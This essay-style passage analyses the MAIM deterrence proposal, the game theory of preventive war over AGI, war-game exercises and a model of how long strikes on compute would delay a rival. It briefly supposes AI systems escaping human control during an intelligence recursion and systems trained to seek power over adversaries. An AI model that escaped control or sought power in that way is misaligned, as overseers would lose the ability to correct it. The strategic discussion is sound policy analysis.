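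Abecassis identified a circularity in the argument for inspections. MAIM's supporters want a state to threaten sabotage so that its rival will accept inspectors, but without inspectors the state may not know when to carry out the threat. He suggests that the state would have to threaten targets not clearly connected with dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres, and he expects states to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with each country's own spying and sabotage and develop a verification system from there. This avoids the circularity if spies can collect enough information to support the first threats. Spies can probably find the leading companies and their largest sites, but not an important discovery that a few researchers keep to themselves. Inspectors who count chips would miss such a discovery too.

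### Knowing when to attack

Even if the attacker can see much of its rival's progress, it still has to decide which development justifies an attack. AI usually improves by small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a country advances so gradually that no single step seems worth a war. Mazarr also sees no obvious threshold at which a government would attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. They consider this the most plausible route to AI dominance, because a country that greatly expanded its research this way might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. People could also easily lose control of what they had built at that point, so even the country's allies would have reason to object.

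Abecassis thinks this line is blurred and comes too late. AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers, and he expects its contribution to grow smoothly, so there may be no single day when the research becomes automatic. A company with AI that can write software on its own, which MAIM would allow, may also need only a short time to switch it to AI research. If the recursion then took days or weeks, as some people find plausible, a foreign government would have almost no time to notice it, confirm it and attack.

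According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections are that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Delaney notes that if progress is too fast, the threatened state is caught unprepared, and that if it is too slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, so the threatened state has no need to attack. The proposed line is therefore most useful if AI progress falls between these extremes.

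Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Courts likewise enforce laws that contain vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that no NATO country ever would. In Hendrycks and Khoja's plan, governments would start with a fairly vague line and make it clearer through talks. If the talks failed, they would use a small act of sabotage to show the rival that it had gone too far.

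These examples show that a threat can work without an exact threshold. But an attack on a power grid is clearly hostile, and the only doubt is how severe it must be to bring a nuclear response. AI research is a normal business activity that becomes threatening only in an advanced form, which people will struggle to recognise. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a judge can settle a disagreement about what is reasonable, but no court could do so between the United States and China before one of them acted. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example.

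Abecassis's solution is to draw the line much earlier, by restricting the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Factories and large data centres are easier to observe than a model's abilities, and an earlier line would give an attacker more time to respond. MIRI's later draft treaty takes a similar approach by limiting training operations. Hendrycks and Khoja are partly open to the idea. They write that if recursion proves too late a line, better transparency could help states commit to earlier ones with a wider safety margin.

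Drawing the line earlier makes some of the other conditions harder to meet. A country must give up far more, including many benefits of advanced AI, as Abecassis acknowledges. The attacker must also risk war over a building several steps away from any danger. A government that might hesitate to bomb a data centre about to produce superintelligence would surely be more reluctant to bomb a chip factory. Abecassis suggests that future research should study combining threats with rewards, such as a promise to share the benefits of AI, which would make the larger sacrifice easier to accept.

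### Whether the attack would work, and whether anyone would believe in it

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already cripple a leading AI project. The hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that it is hard to put underground. Powerful states could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer would need a great deal of time and effort to defend itself against these threats, and that would slow its work.

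The critics expect sabotage to be less effective. An earlier commentary co-written by Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Abecassis considers less violent methods and argues that developers monitor training closely, so they would often notice interference and could restore an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware may differ from site to site and belong to different companies, and its operators could stop an attack from spreading by turning off the power.

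Much of this disagreement comes from not distinguishing between delaying a project and preventing it. Abecassis accepts that sabotage could slow a project, and Hendrycks and Khoja's argument does not require sabotage to stop one permanently. But a developer that expects only a delay will fear the threat less.

Leaders must also believe that the attack will come. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that MAIM needs common knowledge, meaning that each side knows what the other believes. A state that considers racing must be confident that at least one rival takes superintelligence seriously, that this rival will try to stop it, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. He points out that North Korea gambled that nobody would do enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and was right. Superintelligence is a much less definite danger than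 a nuclear bomb, so a racing state might find the same gamble even more attractive. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it, and that someone important may not have heard of it.

A potential attacker has reason to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that possibility before sabotaging an American AI project by cyberattack, and a missile attack would probably be more dangerous still. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than attack.

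Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. But if that threat has protected the power grid, it might also protect American data centres by making China afraid to carry out the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a small, anonymous intrusion into one company's computers is unlikely to start a nuclear war. That is surely true, but such an intrusion is also unlikely to stop a determined superpower, so the threats that are easiest to believe would have the least effect.

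Whether a government would accept the larger risks depends on how much it fears the alternative. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence might even overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, disagrees because an attack that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it properly beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from other networks and find other ways to deliver the warheads. If Fearon is right, a state that fell far behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to start a war over a data centre.

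Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects a disarming attack may strike as readily as one that correctly expects it. Fearon's argument might therefore be correct and still fail to prevent a war, unless he persuades the leaders involved.

Some critics doubt that governments will take superintelligence seriously enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's technology, that military hackers prepare ways to disrupt it even when tensions are low, and that the United States and China both have analysts who understand what is at stake. This makes it believable that someone will prepare an attack, but a president or party leader still has to order it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the present norms against physical attacks to change, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded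 absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until the norms change, a state racing to build superintelligence has reason to suspect a bluff.

### Whether holding back would be safer

Thomas Schelling, the American economist who shaped much of Cold War strategy, treated deterrence as a combination of credible threats and assurances, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains. The other side has no reason to comply unless it is assured that it will be left alone if it does.

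Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of attack under MAIM is a weak deterrent. A country loses its AI project whether it stops in response to the threat or continues and is successfully attacked. Since it loses about as much either way, it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

A hypothetical example illustrates what could change this calculation. Suppose that being first to superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, that sabotage reduces its chance of success to 20 per cent, and that racing under attack causes it losses of 10 in damage and wasted money. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If the government stops while its rival carries on, it gets nothing, so it should race. To make it stop, the attacker would have to push the government's chance of success below 10 per cent or raise its losses above 20. But if stopping would lead both sides to slow down,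 and that is worth 30 to the government, it should stop even though the threat is no stronger.

Making success very unlikely would require better sabotage than most critics think possible. Inflicting greater losses would probably require attacks on targets other than AI, which Abecassis warns would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and make a wider war more likely. He accepts that cautious leaders may give up a project that will probably fail, even if the possible gain is large enough to justify the gamble on paper. But he also thinks fear of a rival's superintelligence could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

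Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on racing. Such a state would have to spend money on defences instead of research. If other states reserved their harshest threats for especially dangerous methods, such as recursion, it might choose safer ones. And if it refused all talks and strengthened its defences, the others would know that its intentions were hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would race whatever the consequences if it expected such a response.

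The first two benefits are plausible, but they amount to slowing and steering a project. To that extent, Hendrycks and Khoja give up the claim that nobody would dare to start one. The inference about hostile intentions is less reliable, because a country may protect its data centres out of fear of thieves, terrorists or the attacks that MAIM's supporters recommend. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient, which China could easily mistake for preparation to race.

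A mutual slowdown remains the most promising part of the case for MAIM. Delaney argues that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably agree to limit its own, but that if it attacked American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. Each government would need a way to check that the other had slowed down. Hendrycks and Khoja also call for verification, arguing that rivals would not trust a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Force might then help to maintain an agreement, but there is less reason to think that it would produce one between countries that did not already want it.

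### A hair-trigger balance

Even if the threat deterred deliberate racing, it could make an accidental war more likely. Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would study the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. They warn that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how a crisis might develop even if neither side were close to superintelligence. American leaders suspect that China believes the United States is close. They expect China to attack for that reason, so they consider attacking first. Chinese leaders can work this out, which gives them a reason to attack even sooner.

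Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would calm such a crisis. They argue that without it, states would have the same fears but no agreed way to act on them, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go straight to war. Under MAIM, governments would discuss their red lines beforehand and begin with limited sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

This reply works only if leaders would otherwise be inclined to attack. In early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that they were. American officials believed that they were ahead and could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw AI as a gradual competition in which using the technology widely mattered as much as having the best model. He also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many steps, with no single moment when one country gains complete dominance. If he is right, adopting MAIM would create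 a danger that barely existed before. But if leaders will come to have the fears that Hendrycks and Khoja describe anyway, talks about red lines and limited responses could reduce the danger. The evidence on official thinking supports Mazarr so far, although leaders might change their minds quickly after a sudden advance.

The balance could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that developers may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Governments may protect important projects with stricter physical security and better surveillance. Even now, the most capable states have rarely managed very damaging cyberattacks, including during wars. If covert sabotage stopped working, an attacker could threaten only missile strikes. It would lose the small early steps that serve as warnings in Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, and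 would have to choose between doing nothing and openly bombing another country. A state whose hackers were too weak to get through could face this choice before others did.

Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage developers from strengthening their defences in ways that look like a drastic escalation. That might preserve the milder options for a time but leave projects open to theft. Mowshowitz expects sabotage by insiders to become harder in any case, as AI takes over more of the work and checks for errors.

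*Against racing to AGI* nevertheless argues that deterrence deserves further study. Deterrence would buy time for safety work and reduce the incentive to race, and a race carries its own risk of nuclear war. The paper does not settle whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk. It also warns that countries that deter one another with AI may train their systems to seek power over an adversary, and that such systems could be harder to control. It is unclear how much worse this would be than ordinary competition.

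On this view, deterrence seems most worth considering if there is substantial evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's dominance is close and governments have few other ways to prevent either. They would then have little time to agree on red lines or set up inspections. To have deterrence available, they would need to do most of that work earlier, while they still doubted they would need it.

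## Game theory, scenarios and simulations on the risk of war

### Why a state in decline might attack

Two governments can go to war over a shift in power even if neither misjudges the other. Political scientists call the cause a commitment problem. A rising state may promise not to use its future strength against its rival, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. James Fearon, who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, gave the standard account of this problem in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He wanted to explain why states fight even though war destroys things they could have divided between them.

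Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would cost each side 20, and the winner would take everything for both years. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning that war. If it waits, its rival builds AGI, and the declining state's chance of winning a war next year falls to 20 per cent.

An attack this year is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the declining state. A war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so its rival could take everything then without provoking a war. Even if the rival handed over the whole 100 this year to keep the peace, the declining state would end up with only 100, less than the 120 it expects from attacking.

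| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War this year | 120 | 40 |
| Peace without a binding promise | at most 100 | at least 100 |
| Binding promise that the declining state gets 65 each year | 130 | 70 |

Both states would prefer the bargain in the last row to a war. But the declining state knows that the rising state, after giving up 65 this year, would do better to break the bargain and keep the full 100 next year.

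Fairly small changes to these assumptions remove the reason to attack. If AGI lowered the declining state's chance of winning only to 60 per cent, the state could still expect 40 from a war next year. Its rival would have to leave it at least that much, so a peaceful settlement could be worth up to 140 to it. With the other numbers unchanged, attacking is the better choice only if the chance falls below 40 per cent. If each side lost 50 in the war, an attack would be worth only 90, and the rival could offer enough this year to prevent it. In a nuclear war, both sides would surely lose more than a quarter of what is in dispute. A peaceful bargain is also possible if the declining state thinks there is less than a 60 per cent chance that its rival's project will shift the balance.

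The example also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. An attack on data centres would usually only delay AI development, and the attacker would later face the same choice again. But a limited strike might do much less damage than a war if the victim did not retaliate.

In such models, the risk of war depends mostly on the size and speed of the shift in power. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a game-theoretic paper with two cases. If AI brings gradual benefits, the lagging country loses more from a conflict than from falling somewhat behind, so it has little reason to attack. If AI brings an abrupt and decisive advantage, the lagging country must strike soon or accept permanent inferiority. A government cannot use game theory to determine which case it is in, because that depends on the technology.

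### How likely a preventive war over AGI would be

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to AGI. They then used three scenarios to examine how pressure to attack might lead to war. They considered what would happen to international stability if rapid progress towards AGI continued, but did not try to establish whether AGI will arrive.

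They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a preventive war is more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop another state from gaining one.

The theory suggests some reasons for this difference. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and roughly what it is worth, while a state that fears a rival's future monopoly must rely on a forecast. AGI may also have given its owner better weapons, cyber tools and defences, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation less harmful. Although the owner is the stronger state, it is also the declining one, because it will lose its advantage when its rival catches up. The United States was in a similar position before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and it did not attack. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the judgement that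 even the more likely kind of war is improbable.

The result is a problem for MAIM, which relies on lagging states to attack before anyone gains a monopoly. Burdette and Demelash do not directly contradict Delaney's 60 per cent estimate that a threatened state would attack and delay a rival, because his figure includes covert cyberattacks that might never lead to war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of their study, distinguishes more clearly between attacks and war. It also rates the probability of war as low, but it compares preserving a monopoly with preventing one in terms of preventive attacks, and a government could carry out several of those without starting a war.

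A war between nuclear powers could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, so even a low probability of war can be a large risk. Comparing the danger of war with the danger from AI therefore requires at least a rough estimate of that probability. A one per cent chance and a one in ten thousand chance are both low, but they would lead to very different conclusions about whether a military policy was worth its risks.

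The estimate also depends on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, asks in his newsletter *Import AI 430* whether the AI race makes war more likely, and answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This is compatible with the study's own conclusion, though it sounds more alarming. War could be unlikely now because few leaders expect AGI to transform the balance of power, and become more likely if more of them come to expect it.

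RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies the actions a state might take to undermine a rival's AI development, drawing on earlier shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons. It concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. In the numerical example, waiting has a lower value for a leader who thinks AGI might mean national ruin and a higher value for one who doubts that the shift in power will come.

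In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) weigh similar considerations without a formal model. The three risks are that a rival wins the race, the race starts a war, or humanity loses control of AI. On war, they doubt, as MAIM's critics do, whether leaders will take superintelligence seriously, whether cyberattacks would be enough, and whether one nuclear power would attack another over work that looks harmless.

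They think states might take the risk anyway, just as the United States risked nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to get Soviet missiles removed from Cuba. They consider this especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. The comparison is limited because the missiles in Cuba were visible and everyone knew what they could do. American leaders also chose a naval blockade and negotiation before any attack, so the crisis is evidence that a government will accept some risk of nuclear war, but not that it will bomb a nuclear power's facilities.

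### Games with and without a shared catastrophe

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a deliberately simple model of the race. Two identical countries, with the same information and the same view of the risks, choose simultaneously between normal and accelerated development. Accelerating means putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives payoff A, while the other receives payoff B when it adopts the technology later.

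Abraham and colleagues find that countries are more likely to accelerate if the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of acceleration. If the perceived risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. They call this result intuitive, and it follows closely from how they set up the game. The model is useful because it requires people to state how large they think the benefits and risks are.

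It also shows that a country's gain from accelerating depends on how much better it is to be first than second, not on A alone. Suppose that accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and that being first is worth 100 (A) and being second is worth 20 (B). The gain is then 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16, before subtracting the added risk. If a latecomer could quickly copy the technology, so that B were 80, the gain would be only 4, and a fairly modest danger would be enough to make the country hold back.

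Neither country in this model can attack the other, so it gives no direct evidence about the probability of war. But the same gap between first and second place should still affect a decision to attack, because a country that would do well in second place has little reason to bomb the leader. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, that gap is smaller than it looks. Frelinger and Mueller's proposed countermeasures to AI-enabled weapons would narrow it further by making the leader's advantage less useful.

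*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to the question of force, because the United States and China can sabotage each other in its games. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives the two countries the highest economic growth, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

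Supporters and critics of MAIM could both cite Root's game. It supports the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other. But in the game, the resulting balance is a trap that leaves both countries worse off than cooperation would, rather than something governments should try to preserve.

Root then adds the possibilities that AGI produces "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, that the countries play the game repeatedly, and that they can launch pre-emptive strikes. He finds that each of these makes competition more attractive and the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier by giving players who expect to meet again a reason to behave well now. That reason weakens if a breakthrough could let one side win outright, since the winner would no longer have to worry about the loser's response. The assumed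 first-mover advantage may therefore explain much of the pessimism in such models.

In his last step, Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and AI that does not pursue its developers' intended goals. He finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. The table below illustrates how, using invented payoffs rather than Root's. "Competing" means racing, sabotage or both. In the lower two rows, each country expects to lose 2 from a shared catastrophe if at least one of them competes.

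| One country's choice | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival competes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back, no shared risk | 3 | 0 |
| Compete, no shared risk | 4 | 1 |
| Hold back, with shared risk | 3 | −2 |
| Compete, with shared risk | 2 | −1 |

Without the shared risk, competing is better whatever the rival does. With the risk, a country does best to hold back if its rival does too, and to compete if its rival competes. Mutual restraint and mutual competition can both last, and which one results depends on whether each government trusts the other to hold back. If the expected loss from the risk were 0.5 instead of 2, competing would still be better in every case.

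Katzke and Futerman (2025) call this situation a trust dilemma and argue that the race to superintelligence is one. People justify an American race by assuming that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions imply that racing is dangerous, because if they are true, China should also see that it faces a mortal threat and may attack before the United States finishes.

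This is a strong objection to anyone who holds both assumptions. Rendall and colleagues raise it against Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States in 2024 to stay well ahead of China and use part of its lead for safety work. They note that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war before the United States succeeded. But the argument does not show that such a war is likely. If Chinese leaders do not believe superintelligence would be decisive, they have no reason to attack, and Katzke's conclusion about conflict no longer follows.

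Shared risk may also fail to produce cooperation if leaders fear defeat more than catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. They compare this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the terms of the table, such officials would put a very low value on holding back while the rival competes, so they would need a great deal of trust that the rival would hold back too.

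Shared risk can strengthen the case for force. In the table, without shared risk, a country that holds back would gain 3 by making its rival hold back too (its payoff would rise from 0 to 3). With shared risk, it would gain 5 (from −2 to 3). This is a simplified version of Yudkowsky's position, which can be based on the same fear as Root's finding. The two differ mainly in whether governments think they can get the rival's agreement without an attack.

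### Speed and secrecy

Another explanation for war, from Fearon's 1995 article, is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, so each side may believe it would win. AI could make this worse because a rival's progress is hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its military computers.

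In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments know little about one another's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period and give everyone a common understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security, and the consequences of that neglect get worse as AI becomes more capable.

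The theory of preventive war supports Brundage more than Kreps on the speed of the transition. A quicker transition leaves less time for misunderstandings, but it also makes the shift in power more abrupt, which is what makes war worthwhile in the first table. Kreps's case is stronger if AGI turns out to be less decisive than people fear, because a quick arrival would then show anxious governments that they had nothing to fight over.

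Transparency has mixed effects as well. It can prevent a mistaken attack on a harmless project. But in the numerical example, a peaceful bargain is possible partly because the declining state doubts that AGI will shift the balance. If inspectors removed that doubt by confirming that a rival was close to a decisive advantage, an attack would become more attractive. Better information therefore makes war less likely only if it is reassuring, or if governments can respond to bad news without force.

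Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project, and each changes a different number in the example. Hardening or concealing the facilities lowers the attacker's chance of success. A threat of retaliation increases the losses the attacker expects. Reassurance and rewards, such as sharing technology, make waiting more attractive. Only this third approach addresses the commitment problem, and it works only if the rising state can bind itself to keep sharing after it becomes stronger.

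Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why such a commitment is hard to arrange. Military and civilian uses of AI are closely mixed and often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join for access to government customers and lucrative markets. The cartel could make it easier to check a promise not to build certain weapons. It would do less about a rival that became dominant through civilian AI, which the cartel would not restrict.

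### Putting people in the crisis

Formal models leave out much that matters in a real crisis, such as bad advice, divided governments and options nobody thought of beforehand. Exercises with human participants can include some of these factors. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers acted out a contest between the United States and China. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced chips.

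The American team used the kind of economic measure that many people would consider safer than force, and still came close to a war without bombing or hacking anything. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect an AI race to make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war. An assessment of military action should therefore not assume that the alternatives carry no risk of escalation.

However, the moderator decided how much the odds had risen, so the number reflects the organisers' views about China. Both teams also believed from the start that reaching AGI first would bring them unimaginable power, so it is not surprising that they took large risks. The exercise does show that experienced people who hold this belief may quickly resort to a drastic measure. In other role-playing games about AI, players have repeatedly made international agreements but struggled to make them last.

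RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on its "Day After AGI" exercises. The organisers present an urgent crisis for American national or economic security that also marks a step towards a future transformed by AI. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the participants in working out what the crisis means for the United States.

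This format is useful for finding gaps in American planning. It is much less useful for estimating the probability of war, because the organisers choose the opening crisis and the participants face no real consequences for their decisions. Hundreds of runs do not solve that problem if they share the same assumptions. Organisers could learn more about the causes of escalation by running one scenario many times, telling some groups that being first brings a decisive advantage and others that latecomers can soon catch up. If the second set rarely chose force, that would be some evidence that the expected advantage, more than the technology itself, drove participants towards war.

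## A quantitative model of how much delay strikes would buy

Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays a rival by at least six months, but he does not estimate how much an attacker would have to destroy to gain that time. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates this for kinetic strikes by the United States or China on each other's compute. Its author concludes that even extensive strikes would delay progress towards superintelligence by roughly one to five years, and that a government determined to keep racing would eventually reach it. Because the model contains many guesses, its explanation of why the delays are so short is its most useful part.

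### The inputs

The model defines delay as the extra time that the attacked country needs to reach a capability target. Each target is an amount of effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training, adjusted for the quality of the methods. If a new algorithm gives the same performance with half the operations, a developer's chips count for twice as much. The targets match two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence.

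The next input is the amount of compute each country will have. The model takes worldwide growth from an existing forecast, and uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, to estimate national shares and the sizes of individual sites. Data on China are sparse, so its share comes from two estimates in the newsletter ChinaTalk. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds up the chips that China has bought legally, smuggled in, made itself or used remotely in other countries. The total is equivalent to about 2.8 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, or 14 per cent of some 20 million worldwide. Nick Corvino's follow-up estimates how much compute Chinese developers need and arrives at nearly the same total.

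The agreement is reassuring, but Zakaria's 90 per cent range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 per cent of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The strike model lowers China's share from 14 to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States will by then have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access.

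Losing chips also slows the search for better algorithms, because developers use chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research themselves. The strike model uses the AI Futures Project's relationship between hardware and software progress.

The author then varies the share of national compute that the attacker destroys, whether the attacker also hits the chip supply chain, whether the strikes continue, and whether the government gives the surviving compute to its leading AI developer.

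### Why destroyed chips matter less than they seem

In the model, destroying 50–90% of a country's existing compute in one attack has very little effect on its timeline, mainly because the country adds chips so quickly. If its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will add one and a half times as many chips over the next year as it owns today.

A simple example shows how the losses wash out. Suppose that the stock of compute grows g-fold a year, and that an attacker destroys a fraction f of it once. New chips still arrive on the old schedule. Without the attack, the stock after t years is g<sup>t</sup> times today's. With the attack, it is g<sup>t</sup> − f. To reach M times today's stock, the country must therefore wait until g<sup>t</sup> equals M + f, where previously it had to wait only until g<sup>t</sup> equalled M. The difference between the two dates is

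delay = ln(1 + f/M) / ln(g) years.

If the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the stock (f = 0.9) and g is 2.5, a project that needs only as much compute as the country had before the attack (M = 1) is delayed by about eight months. A project that needs ten times as much (M = 10) is delayed by about five weeks, because the destroyed chips would have been a small part of the compute it eventually used.

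By the same arithmetic, China would fall about six months behind its previous schedule if stricter enforcement of export controls reduced its share from 14 to 9 per cent. Stricter enforcement might therefore delay China about as much as some of the strikes would. About a million of Zakaria's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are in data centres outside China. The United States would have to attack third countries to bomb those, but it could try to make cloud companies stop serving Chinese customers.

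The formula leaves out several factors. While chips are scarce, the country would do less of the research that improves its algorithms, which would lengthen the delay. Damage to chip factories would lengthen it too, because new chips would not arrive on schedule. Better software would shorten the delay by reducing the hardware a project needs. If training became three times as efficient each year despite the attack, the eight-month delay would shrink to just over five months.

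### Three scales of attack

The author groups the attacks into minimal, medium and maximal strikes.

| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal, on data centres | 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | Factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but shrinking as the country installs more chips |
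| Medium | Both of the above | Much the same peak, but the attack remains effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

Few factories make or package the most advanced chips, and the author thinks destroying them would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years. The medium attack also strikes data centres, which makes the country more dependent on the chips those factories would have made.

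In the maximal attack, few chips get made and the attacker destroys most of those that reach a data centre. In an extension of the example, if the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the stock and of every later delivery, the country always has a tenth of the compute it planned, which puts it about two and a half years behind. If damaged factories also cut production to a tenth of the plan, the country has only a hundredth of the chips it planned, and the delay rises to about five years. Such an attack would mean years of bombing, which the author expects would make a later peace much harder to negotiate.

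None of the model's scenarios produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, so the upper part of the one-to-five-year range depends on attacking earlier. The range is also only a rough summary. A comment on *How Slower Does Takeoff Go with 10 Less Compute*, apparently about the same model, gives a delay of about 7.5 years for an early attack that removes 90 per cent of the leading laboratory's present and future compute and damages the supply chain. If the same attack comes shortly before the end of training, the delay is six months.

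### Early attacks and late evidence

The main text of *How Slower Does Takeoff Go with 10 Less Compute* helps explain that decline by comparing a company whose research compute stops growing with one whose research compute falls to a tenth and stays there. In the median case, the second company takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

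The slowdown is less than tenfold partly because a tenth of the compute still produces more than a tenth of the useful research. Suppose research effort falls by a factor k, and the whole process becomes N times slower. The weakened company trains with a tenth of the hardware for N times as long, so it applies N/10 as much hardware and needs software that is 10/N times better to reach the same capability. Further improvements also become harder as software gets better, at a rate described by β. This gives

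N = k × (10/N)<sup>β</sup>.

With the invented values k = 4 and β = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

If an attack makes the remaining work take six times as long, the delay is five times the time that was left. A company two years from its goal would be delayed by ten years, and one two months away by ten months, so the attacker gains less by waiting. These figures assume that the company never replaces its lost chips, so they overstate what a single attack would do.

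Preventing growth in compute can also matter more than destroying existing compute. In a run of the AI Futures Model with one forecaster's settings, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 postpones the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. The date of the freeze strongly affects that result. Still, governments that agreed early to stop adding chips, and kept to the agreement, might gain more time than a late attacker could.

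The case for using force is weakest early on, when nobody has seen a system powerful enough to justify a war and forecasts of when one might appear differ by many years. But a government that waited for Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, fully automated AI research, would be attacking close to the point where strikes cause the shortest delays in the model. By then the rival might already have most of the chips it needed, in which case bombing chip factories would accomplish little.

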